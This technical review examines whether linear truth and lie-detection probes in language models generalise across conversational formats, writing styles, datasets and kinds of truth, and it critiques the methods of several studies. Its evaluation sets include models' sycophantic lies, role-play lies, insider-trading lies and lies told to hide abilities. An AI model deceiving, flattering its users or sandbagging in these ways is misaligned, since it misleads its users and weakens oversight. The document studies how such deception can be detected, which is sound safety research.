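Bürger and colleagues found that a probe trained on single statements could detect lies at the end of short role-play conversations. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested what happens when the conversation continues. They put 5,202 affirmative and negated statements into three conversational formats. Each format had a short version that ended with an assistant's true or false reply, and a longer version that added unrelated small talk after it. The replies were written in advance, so the study concerns false statements in the input, not a model's decision to lie.

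Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and always read the activation at the last token of the conversation. They tested the probes on topics outside the training data. Probes trained on plain statements worked fairly well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversational format did not solve the problem, so the change from statements to conversations was not the main cause.

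One remedy is to end every training and test conversation with a fixed phrase that asks the model to judge whether the conversation contains truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations in all three formats. A control phrase that asked the model to count letters helped less, but still more than no phrase. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving all conversations the same ending, and the rest from asking about truth. The truth-or-lies phrase slightly reduced transfer between different short formats, although average performance over all formats still improved.

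These accuracies would be hard to reach on a single new conversation, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each topic and format before testing, which requires a set of conversations of the same kind. Their results show that the direction generalises, but a working detector would also need a threshold that generalises.

If the researcher knows where the statement ends, a simpler remedy is to apply the probe to the activation at the end of the assistant's reply. In these models, later tokens cannot change earlier activations, so the probe gives the same score whether or not small talk follows, without a special phrase. The phrase is more useful when nobody has marked which sentences to check, or when one score has to cover the whole conversation.

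## Testing new topics and new datasets

A direction that works on negated and reworded statements may still depend on the topic of its training data or on how that data was compiled. Researchers test this by applying the probe, without retraining, to statements about other topics or from other datasets. With several datasets, they can train a probe on each, test every probe on all of them, and collect the scores in a transfer table.

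### Building a transfer table

In a transfer table, each row is a training set and each column is a test set. The example below comes from *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the study of medical answers in four writing styles. Each cell is an AUC averaged over four models, and all cells use the same 100 held-out facts.

| Trained on | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Colloquial |
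|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.696 |
| Patient | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.640 | 0.702 |
| Clinical note | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| Colloquial | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.730 |

In the first row, the textbook probe's AUC falls from 0.780 on its own style to an average of 0.685 on the other three, a loss of 0.095. The clinical notes column shows that this style is hard for every probe, as even the one trained on it reaches only 0.684. On average, the three other styles' own probes score 0.735 on their own style. About half of the textbook probe's loss (0.045) therefore arises because the other styles are harder to classify, and the rest (0.05) because its direction was fitted on a different style.

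Readers need the diagonal to interpret any low score in the table. If a probe trained on the test dataset also scores low, the model may not have learned the facts, or their truth may not be linearly readable. If that probe scores high, their truth is linearly readable, but the transferred direction does not capture it.

The researcher should choose the layer and the penalty for each row using only that row's training set. Datasets that cover the same facts, such as Marks and Tegmark's cities and negated cities, should be split by fact in the same way, so that no fact appears in both training and test data. Reporting every cell also helps, since an average can hide a reversed ranking.

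### Marks and Tegmark's transfers

Marks and Tegmark published the best-known early transfer results in 2023. They used five training sets: cities, cities with their negations, "larger than" comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons together, and the non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings. They fitted logistic regression and difference-of-means probes on these sets, and also used contrast-consistent search where they had pairs of opposite statements. They tested the probes on all their true/false datasets in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

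In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison had over 95% accuracy on the Spanish translations with every method. The comparisons and translations share neither a topic nor a sentence pattern, and Garg's wording-only classifier performs at chance on the same transfer.

Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites improved average accuracy. When they added negated statements about cities to the original ones, most of the gain was on negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although number comparisons are very different from the statements in the other datasets. They attribute the improvement to opposites cancelling out features other than truth, such as whether the first number is larger.

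Probes also generalised better in the larger models. The difference of means did worse than the other methods in the smallest model but about as well in the other two. The exception, which remained unexplained, was that it did poorly in the 70-billion-parameter model when trained on cities and negated cities.

Some of the transfers in these averages do not test new facts. When the training and test datasets differed, Marks and Tegmark used the whole test dataset. The negated and joined city statements use the same cities as the original city dataset, so a probe trained on that dataset was trained on many of the same facts. Results on translations, companies and other unrelated datasets are better evidence that a direction works on new topics.

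### Changing one thing at a time

Two datasets usually differ in several ways. Trivia questions and medical exam questions differ in topic, but also in length, how their writers came up with the wrong answers, and how many of the facts the model knows. If a probe fails to transfer from one to the other, we cannot tell from the score alone which difference was responsible.

Mishra and colleagues tried to separate three of these differences. They tested the effect of style by keeping the facts and changing the writing. To test the effect of medical specialty, they matched 351 of their 500 facts to 15 specialties, then trained on seven and tested on the other eight, all in textbook style. They repeated this with five random divisions of the specialties. To test the effect of the dataset, they applied the textbook probe to 500 questions each from MMLU-medical, which covers subjects such as anatomy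 and genetics, and MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

| What changed | AUC before | AUC after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.780 | 0.685 | 0.095 |
| Medical specialty | 0.784 | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| Dataset: MMLU-medical | 0.772 | 0.653 | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.21 |

The loss for new specialties is small, but the estimate is rough. Each "before" score comes from only about 33 facts, and the change for individual models and divisions ranged from a loss of 0.120 to a gain of 0.058. The specialties differed much more in difficulty, with an AUC pooled over models and styles of 0.71 for rheumatology and 0.86 for nephrology. A specialty can therefore be hard for a probe even if the direction transfers to it well.

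Two further checks supported the style result. When a second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote 100 of the facts, the average loss was 0.079. The original loss changed by at most 0.0023 when wrong answers that the rewriting had distorted were removed.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that changing the dataset reduces performance more than changing the style. But in their table, they used the best layer for each test style, while for datasets they kept the layer that was best on textbook prose. If that layer is used for both, the loss is 0.160 for styles and 0.12 for MMLU-medical. If MMLU-medical gets its own best layer instead, its loss is about 0.10, almost the same as for styles. Only MedMCQA has a clearly larger loss than a change of style.

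### What goes wrong on MedMCQA

MedMCQA questions are short, while MedQA questions describe a patient at length. To test whether this difference was the problem, Mishra and colleagues had Claude rewrite 100 MedMCQA questions in the MedQA format and leave the answers unchanged. For example, "Concentric teeth bite mark on forearm, what to do next?" became a description of a 28-year-old woman arriving at an emergency department. The average question grew from 14 to 58 words. In another version, Claude rewrote both the questions and the answers in textbook style.

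| MedMCQA version | Average AUC of the MedQA probe |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.561 |
| Questions rewritten, answers unchanged | 0.559 |
| Questions and answers rewritten | 0.727 |

Rewriting the questions made no difference, so their format is unlikely to be the main cause, although 100 facts are too few to exclude a small effect. Mishra and colleagues rule out topic and style because their combined losses would be smaller than 0.21. They think the most plausible remaining cause is the way the exam's wrong answers were written, which may have made them especially tempting.

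The last row of the table suggests instead that the wording of the answers matters more than the mistakes they contain. The AUC rose by 0.17 after the rewriting, which was meant to keep every wrong answer wrong and so should have left the medical mistakes just as tempting as before.

Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones in the rewritten texts. A classifier that only counts words had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77 on those texts, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. A probe trained on rewritten MedQA answers could have learned to use length, which would help it on rewritten MedMCQA items but not on the originals.

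Mishra and colleagues report the length difference but argue that it does not affect their comparisons, because they built all inputs by the same procedure. But Claude had not rewritten the original MedMCQA items, so this argument does not cover them. When the team trained and tested probes on the original MedQA answers, where length is uninformative, the average AUC was only 0.653, which matches the textbook probe's score on MMLU-medical. Much of the apparent drop in performance on new datasets may therefore come from losing the length cue that rewriting had added to the training data.

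Length does not fully explain the probe's success. Mishra and colleagues also tested it on 84 medical questions posted on Reddit, with correct and incorrect claims of almost equal length. The AUC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two Gemma models. Rewriting may also have helped by turning terse answers into full claims that are easier for the model to evaluate. Training a probe on the original MedQA answers and testing it on the original MedMCQA answers would show how much of the loss remains without the length cue.

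### A good AUC with a threshold that no longer works

New data can shift a probe's scores so that the old cut-off no longer works, even if the probe still ranks answers fairly well. The table shows this for the textbook probe on Llama-3-8B. The best cut-off is the probability above which calling an answer correct gets the most labels right. Mishra and colleagues chose it on the test data, so the figures in the last column are optimistic.

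| Test style | AUC | Accuracy with cut-off 0.5 | Best cut-off | Accuracy with best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.740 | 0.64 | 0.765 |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.645 | 0.97 | 0.675 |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 0.595 | 1.00 | 0.650 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.630 | 0.04 | 0.680 |

The AUCs for patient and colloquial language are similar, but the best cut-offs are at opposite ends of the scale. Applying a cut-off of 0.97 to colloquial answers would reject many correct ones, and applying a cut-off of 0.04 to patient language would accept many wrong ones.

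The direction of the shift also depends on the model. On clinical notes, half of the 200 answers were correct. The accuracy and F1 scores that Mishra and colleagues report imply that, with a cut-off of 0.5, the Gemma-3-4B probe classified about 15 answers as correct and the Qwen2.5-7B probe about 158. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.613 and 0.623.

The probe's probabilities are also misleading. To measure this, Mishra and colleagues sort the answers into ten groups by predicted probability and compute

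calibration error = Σ (n_g / n) × |share correct in group g − average probability in group g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and n is the total. If the answers in a group have an average probability of 0.95 but only 70% of them are correct, the group's gap is 0.25. By convention, a total below 0.05 counts as well calibrated. The average over the 16 combinations of model and style was 0.341.

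Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores of some labelled examples, reduced the error to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because there were too few examples to fit it well. Even with Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations had an error below 0.05. A high AUC does not rule out this problem, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

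Thresholds can also make a transfer look worse than it is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests probes for correct answers on every pairing of three datasets and measures how far their accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common label. For a Llama model, this margin averages 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and 15.2 points on other datasets. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the average margin on other datasets is negative. The paper interprets this as a difference between the models' representations. But Gemma's two sharpest drops are both on transfers to PopQA, and if PopQA has a different share of correct answers from the training datasets, an unchanged threshold could cause some of the loss. AUCs for the same transfers would show whether the probes also failed to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

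Someone who wants to flag individual statements in a new dataset therefore needs labelled examples from it to set the threshold, even if the direction transfers.

### Statements that take several steps to check

New statements can be harder than the training statements even when they use the same facts. Poulis and colleagues tested this by building counting tasks from city statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Other versions list five cities, or six cities with counts for two countries. All the tasks rely on knowing where cities are, so a drop in the score is unlikely to be due to missing knowledge.

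At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple city statements work on negated and joined statements but mostly fail on the longer lists. Training on a counting task does not solve the problem. A probe trained on two-city lists has an AUC of about 1.0 on new two-city lists but only 0.57 on five-city lists, where a probe trained on five-city lists reaches 0.82. About 0.18 of the drop in AUC is therefore because truth is harder to read in the longer lists, and the other 0.25 is because the direction learned from the shorter lists does not fit the longer ones.

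The two-city task may not require counting, since checking whether both cities are in the country is enough. This shortcut no longer works with three cities. When a probe is trained and tested on the same list length, its score drops from two cities to three but hardly falls further with four or five. This suggests that the need to count affects the score more than the length of the list does.

Arithmetic gives a similar result. Probes trained on one-step sums do much worse on two-step sums, and even worse on three-step sums. Probes trained on two-step sums have AUCs below 0.65 on three-step sums.

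A probe can detect whether a calculated claim is true only if the model has computed this by the token where the researcher reads the activation. The models in this study are fairly small, and a model that counts more reliably might have a readable truth direction for longer lists. The harder statements are also longer, so the study does not fully separate the effect of the number of steps from that of text length.

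### From given statements to a model's own answers

Many transfer studies use probes to predict something slightly different, whether a model's own answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested such probes on ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film-review sentiment and sentences that test for gender bias. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and let the models answer freely.

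The linear probes worked best when they read the activation at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7B-Instruct, reading there instead of at the last token raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85.

These probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks they did no better than simple confidence scores computed from the model's output, and sometimes did worse. Comparing probes with these scores is a stricter test than requiring an AUC above 0.5, because a probe that detects only low confidence could beat chance on many datasets. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

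The transfer failures alone do not show that the model lacks a single representation of truth. Correctly classifying a film review is a different kind of success from correctly naming a capital city, and each dataset has its own wording patterns. A probe that relied on those patterns would fail on other datasets even if the model had such a representation. Comparing the directions themselves is a more direct test.

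The model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct is another useful baseline for a new dataset. Mishra and colleagues asked each model whether the medical answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This matched the probe on the two larger models, and its average loss between styles was smaller (0.063 against 0.095). However, a poor prompt can make this baseline too weak. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), an untuned prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 0.418, which is below chance. A probe that beats such a baseline may only have found information that a better prompt would also elicit.

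### Labels that make some shortcuts useless

A November 2026 paper, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tries to improve transfer by changing the labels. It takes answers that a model gave to TriviaQA questions and adds the word "True" or "False" after each one. The probe then predicts whether this word matches the answer's correctness:

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
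|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

The training data contain equal numbers of all four combinations. Even if correct answers were always shorter than wrong ones, half of the short answers would have the label 1, so neither length alone nor the added word alone would predict the label.

The paper trains probes on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using answers to 20,000 TriviaQA questions. It then tests them without retraining on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. The table gives AUCs. The last column is for a non-linear probe trained in the usual way, on correct and wrong answers without an added word. A dash means the score was not significantly above chance.

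| Model and test set | Non-linear | Covariance-corrected | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Usual labels, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | – | – | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
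| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

With the new labels, the non-linear probe beats the usual probe in five of the six tests. On TriviaQA itself, the usual probe is better for Gemma and Llama. We would expect this pattern if the usual labels let a probe learn cues that work only on TriviaQA. But the two probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

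The paper also concludes that a single linear direction misses some of the transferable information. The labels make this hard to judge, because they are the XOR of the answer's correctness and the added word. A linear probe cannot compute XOR by itself, so it can succeed only if the model's activations already represent whether the word matches the answer. A non-linear probe can read correctness along one direction and the added word along another, then combine them. It could therefore outperform the linear probe even if the model represents correctness perfectly linearly.

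The same ability lets a non-linear probe use the shortcut that the labels were meant to block. If correct answers are short, the probe can learn that the label is 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long answer followed by "False". The paper lists this as an open question. The scheme protects better against the shortcut when the probe is linear, but it can still fail if the model itself represents such combinations, as LLaMA-2-13B did with "Alice" and "not".

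The linear results are therefore more informative about truth directions. The covariance-corrected probe has AUCs of 0.71, 0.61 and 0.63 on new TriviaQA questions for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and 0.70, 0.63 and 0.64 on HaluEval. The information it finds is weak but transfers almost without loss. On PopQA, which asks about obscure entities, the result depends more on the model. The models also asked for clarification more often on PopQA, and the automatic labelling counted these replies as wrong answers.

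The added word limits where the probes can be used. At the end of an answer with no added word, the non-linear probe still had an AUC of 0.70 for Gemma. For Llama only two linear probes were significantly above chance, at about 0.56, and for Qwen none were.

### Do hallucination detectors work outside their training data?

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, give the most negative answer. They studied RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions about a text, summarise a text, or turn structured data into prose. Human annotators marked the outputs that contained hallucinations.

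For LLaMA-2-7B, the hallucination rate was 86% for structured data, 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags all outputs based on structured data and no others has an AUC of 0.71 on the whole dataset. The published detectors in the comparison scored between 0.70 and 0.75. Logistic regression on the activations had an AUC of 0.80 over all three tasks but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, so much of its overall score evidently came from recognising the task.

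The logistic probe had an AUC of 0.51 when it was trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Transfer between the three RAGTruth tasks was about as poor, with an average AUC of 0.52. But the probes in that experiment scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task they were trained on, so they had learned little that could transfer. The near-chance results are good evidence against these particular detectors, but weaker evidence that no direction could transfer.

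*TriLens* (2026) reports much better results for transfer between four benchmarks, including SQuAD2, TriviaQA and HaluEval. Its detector converts the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities and measures how spread out they are. The table compares it with two earlier detectors, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

| Detector | Average AUC, same benchmark | Average AUC, other benchmarks | Loss |
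|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 | 0.059 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.087 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's | 0.778 | 0.678 | 0.100 |

All twelve of the new detector's transfer scores are above 0.79. This is strong evidence that a hallucination detector can work on other benchmarks, but it is not strong evidence that a truth direction can. The spread of the probabilities measures the model's uncertainty, which often accompanies wrong answers to many kinds of question. A detector based on this spread could miss a false answer the model gives confidently.

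Azaria and Mitchell's method, tested in both studies, is close to chance on SQuAD in the first (0.55) and loses 0.10 in the second, so the choice of datasets matters as much as the detector. RAGTruth's labels record whether an output is faithful to a source text, and its mix of tasks gave detectors an easy shortcut. TriviaQA and similar datasets label answers by whether they are factually correct, which is closer to what truth probes are meant to detect. A detector that transfers between trivia datasets still needs a separate test before anyone uses it to check summaries.

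## Testing whether one direction covers different kinds of truth

Probes trained on different datasets often fail on each other's data, but this doesn't prove that the model lacks a truth direction common to those datasets. Each probe may have learned some other direction that separated its own training statements better than the shared one. For example, a probe trained only on affirmative statements may not learn a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements.

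### The case against a shared direction

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that no single direction covers truth across different tasks. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from seven datasets, and a language model judged whether the answers were correct. Three of the datasets test general knowledge (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA). The others contain questions about a given passage (SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ), simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) and harder maths problems (GSM8K). For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic-regression probe to predict correctness from the last-layer activation at the end of the answer.

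The probes transferred fairly well among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. To find out why, Azizian and colleagues compared the directions u and v of each pair of probes by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. Most pairs were below 0.5, while TriviaQA and NQ were above 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in how much AUC the probes lost.

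They then trained probes with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, to find which of the 3,584 dimensions each probe needs. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of these dimensions. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh still gave much lower AUCs than training on the seventh itself. A more complex classifier, which routes each activation to some of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

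A further test asked whether the missing direction could be a mixture of the other six. Azizian and colleagues restricted the probe to

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

where w₁ to w₆ are the directions from the other datasets, and used labels from the seventh dataset to choose the six multipliers. This also did worse than an unrestricted probe, so part of the best direction for each dataset lies outside what the others provide. But the rest of it could still be shared.

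"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these results. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions have a cosine similarity of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.017. A similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 is far below the 1 expected from a single common direction, but far above what random directions would give.

Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven datasets. It performed almost as well as the seven specialised probes, and so did a probe made by adding the specialised probes' weights together. The success of the summed probe is compatible with a shared direction as well as with orthogonal ones, because seven identical directions would add up without any loss. Azizian and colleagues take it as evidence of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with each other, but only directions that point partly in opposite ways interfere.

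More recent measurements show even lower similarities. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on general science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. No cosine similarity between two of these directions is above 0.31, and most are between −0.17 and 0.17.

### The case for one, from 41 training datasets

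Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that earlier probes had failed to transfer because each had learned patterns specific to a single dataset. Their results for LLaMA-2-7B-chat probes trained only on TruthfulQA support this. A logistic regression probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA items but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where chance is 50%. The accuracy of a difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%.

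They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The table shows average accuracy for training data increasingly similar to the test data. The last column shows the better of two methods that don't use a probe: asking the model whether the answer is correct, and using the probability it assigns to the answer.

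| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Best method without a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of task only | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Also other datasets of the same kind | 71.4% | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| Also the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% | 68.7% |

The first row matters most because the probe had no training data from the kind of task it was tested on. Its accuracy of about 70% is well above the 51% to 54% of the TruthfulQA probes. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of training data mattered more than the number of examples. With the difference of means, the first row would be 77.1% for Mistral-7B and 73.9% for LLaMA-2-13B-chat, though simply asking LLaMA-2-13B-chat gave 72.7%.

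The improvement from training on the test dataset itself suggests that dataset quirks were still a problem. More than half of logistic regression's gain between the second and third rows comes from the two summary datasets, one of which rises from 65.6% to 90.2%. Where a text-generation dataset had no false answers, Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4-turbo write them. A probe can learn to recognise GPT-4-turbo's style, which could also raise its accuracy on unseen tasks with false answers from the same model. A text-only baseline on the same transfers would measure how much this helps.

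"True" also has a looser meaning in some of these datasets. For a sentence-completion item, the correct answer is the most sensible ending, which need not be a fact. On COPA, one such dataset, the probability of the ending alone scored 72.5%, slightly higher than either probe in the first row.

Liu and colleagues picked the attention heads that best predicted correctness across the training datasets and joined their outputs into one long vector. Probes on ordinary layer activations were at least 3 points less accurate than probes on this vector. The results are therefore more direct evidence for a shared linear readout from several parts of the model than for a shared direction within one layer.

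### The Truthfulness Spectrum study

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that both sides are partly right, because a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one kind of truth finds a mixture of these directions.

They tested this on five kinds of statement:

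| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a wrong action | "This is not wrong", about the same action |

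Ying and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, then removed poor ones by hand. They took about 4,000 ethical examples from an existing collection.

They added several kinds of lie. For the sycophantic lies, they first asked the model science and maths questions to see what it would answer by itself. Then they asked again, with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model gave up its original choice to agree with the expert. In the honest examples, the expert favoured the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the expert whether it was lying or being honest. Three existing tests provided lies told during role-play, lies about insider trading and lies told to hide abilities.

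Another set reversed the usual labels. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe that tracks factual truth should have an AUC near 0 on this set, so a low AUC is not evidence against a truth direction.

The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over the reply, and the main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and the reversed set. The transfer between the five kinds may be slightly overstated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer that maximised it.

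They then trained a single probe on all the domains together. It did well on every domain, about as well as the best individual probe for each. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the separate probes had failed to find it.

### Why success on every training domain is not transfer

The single probe's test examples were new, but their domains were not. A probe can do well on such a test even if the domains have nothing in common. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and each kind of truth affects only one of them:

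| Domain | True | False | Scores with w = (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 and −1 |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 1 and −1 |
| Fiction | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 and 0 |

Suppose a model represents truth about geography, arithmetic and fiction along three perpendicular axes. A geography probe then has the direction (1, 0, 0) and gives every arithmetic statement a score of 0, so its AUC on arithmetic is 0.5. The arithmetic probe fails on geography in the same way. A probe trained on both domains has the direction (1, 1, 0), which is the sum of two unrelated directions. It classifies both domains perfectly but scores at chance on fiction. A model with thousands of dimensions has room for many such sums, so success on all the training domains is weak evidence of a common truth direction. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction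 could be a sum of specific ones.

To test whether one direction covers different kinds of truth, the researcher leaves out one domain, trains on the rest, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each domain. The researcher also has to choose the layer and penalty without using the missing domain. Domains that are nearly the same should be left out together. For example, leaving out TriviaQA is a weak test if the equally general questions of NQ remain in the training data.

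In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on six datasets of honest and dishonest replies, also with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. When probes were trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth, the average was 0.850. The more varied training data closed nearly half of the gap, which agrees with Liu and colleagues, but these probes still did worse than probes trained on the dataset they were tested on.

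The best evidence in the Spectrum study that the five kinds of truth share a direction is that separately trained probes transfer between them, and these results involve unseen domains. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that probes for one-step sums work on statements about cities. There is no comparable result for sycophantic lies, and the single probe could have learned them separately.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

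Ying and colleagues also removed directions from the activations to see what remained. One method repeatedly trains a probe, takes its direction v, scaled to length 1, and replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − (v·x)v

The activations then no longer vary along v, so the next probe has to find a direction perpendicular to it. When the probes were trained on all domains, the first five directions were all accurate across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. Truth in these datasets can therefore be read along several perpendicular directions, and a probe can find one without finding the others.

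The researchers then removed directions common to smaller groups of domains, for a total of between 14 and 22 directions (the main text and the appendix give different counts). New probes trained on one domain still worked on that domain but were mostly close to chance on the others. The directions these probes found are the study's domain-specific directions. They fail to transfer partly because the procedure had already removed whatever did transfer. They might also track the wording of one dataset instead of a special kind of truth, because each dataset has its own style of falsehood.

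The other erasure experiment is more informative. It used LEACE, a method that changes the activations as little as possible while making it impossible for any linear classifier to predict a chosen label. Ying and colleagues erased the label for one kind of truth, then trained a new probe on each kind. The AUC fell to about 0.5 on the erased kind, as intended, but the probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly. If every kind had depended on the same direction, those probes would have failed too.

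Transfer still worked between some pairs of the remaining domains but failed completely between others, depending on which kind had been erased. This fits with directions being shared by some domains but not all, and it rules out the simplest version of a universal truth direction, in which nothing else in the activations separates true from false.

The general and specific directions also affected output differently. Ying and colleagues added each direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the model's odds of giving the correct answer over a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. On average, specific directions raised these odds by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small. The general direction was partly fitted to sycophantic lies, which may be why it did not help with factual questions.

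### How post-training changes sycophantic lies

Developers turn base models, which only predict text, into chat models through further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of several models. They trained probes on the statements, excluding the ethical ones, and tested the probes on sycophantic lies. For the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.74 in both base versions, but 0.59 and 0.62, respectively, in the chat versions. The directions for ordinary truth and sycophantic honesty were also less similar in the chat versions.

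Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The experiment shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. In two pairs of Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights. In practice, a truth probe validated on a base model needs to be tested again after post-training, and factual statements are poor training data for a probe meant to detect sycophancy.

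### When perpendicular probes agree

The dispute also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Two probes can therefore be perpendicular and still give the same ranking:

| Statement | Activation | Score with u = (1, 0) | Score with v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 |
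| True | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| False | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| False | (−3, −4) | −3 | −4 |

The cosine similarity of u and v is 0, but both probes have an AUC of 1 and put the statements in the same order. They agree because the two coordinates rise and fall together in these data.

Ying and colleagues use a version that takes this into account, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

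Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, for true and false statements together. In the example, the coordinates have variances of 5 and 10 and a covariance of 7, so the weighted similarity is 7/√(5 × 10), or 0.99. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores on the test data.

Two directions can also have a high ordinary cosine similarity but a negative weighted similarity. For example, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.92. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 100, the weighted similarity is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6, so the two probes tend to rank statements in opposite orders.

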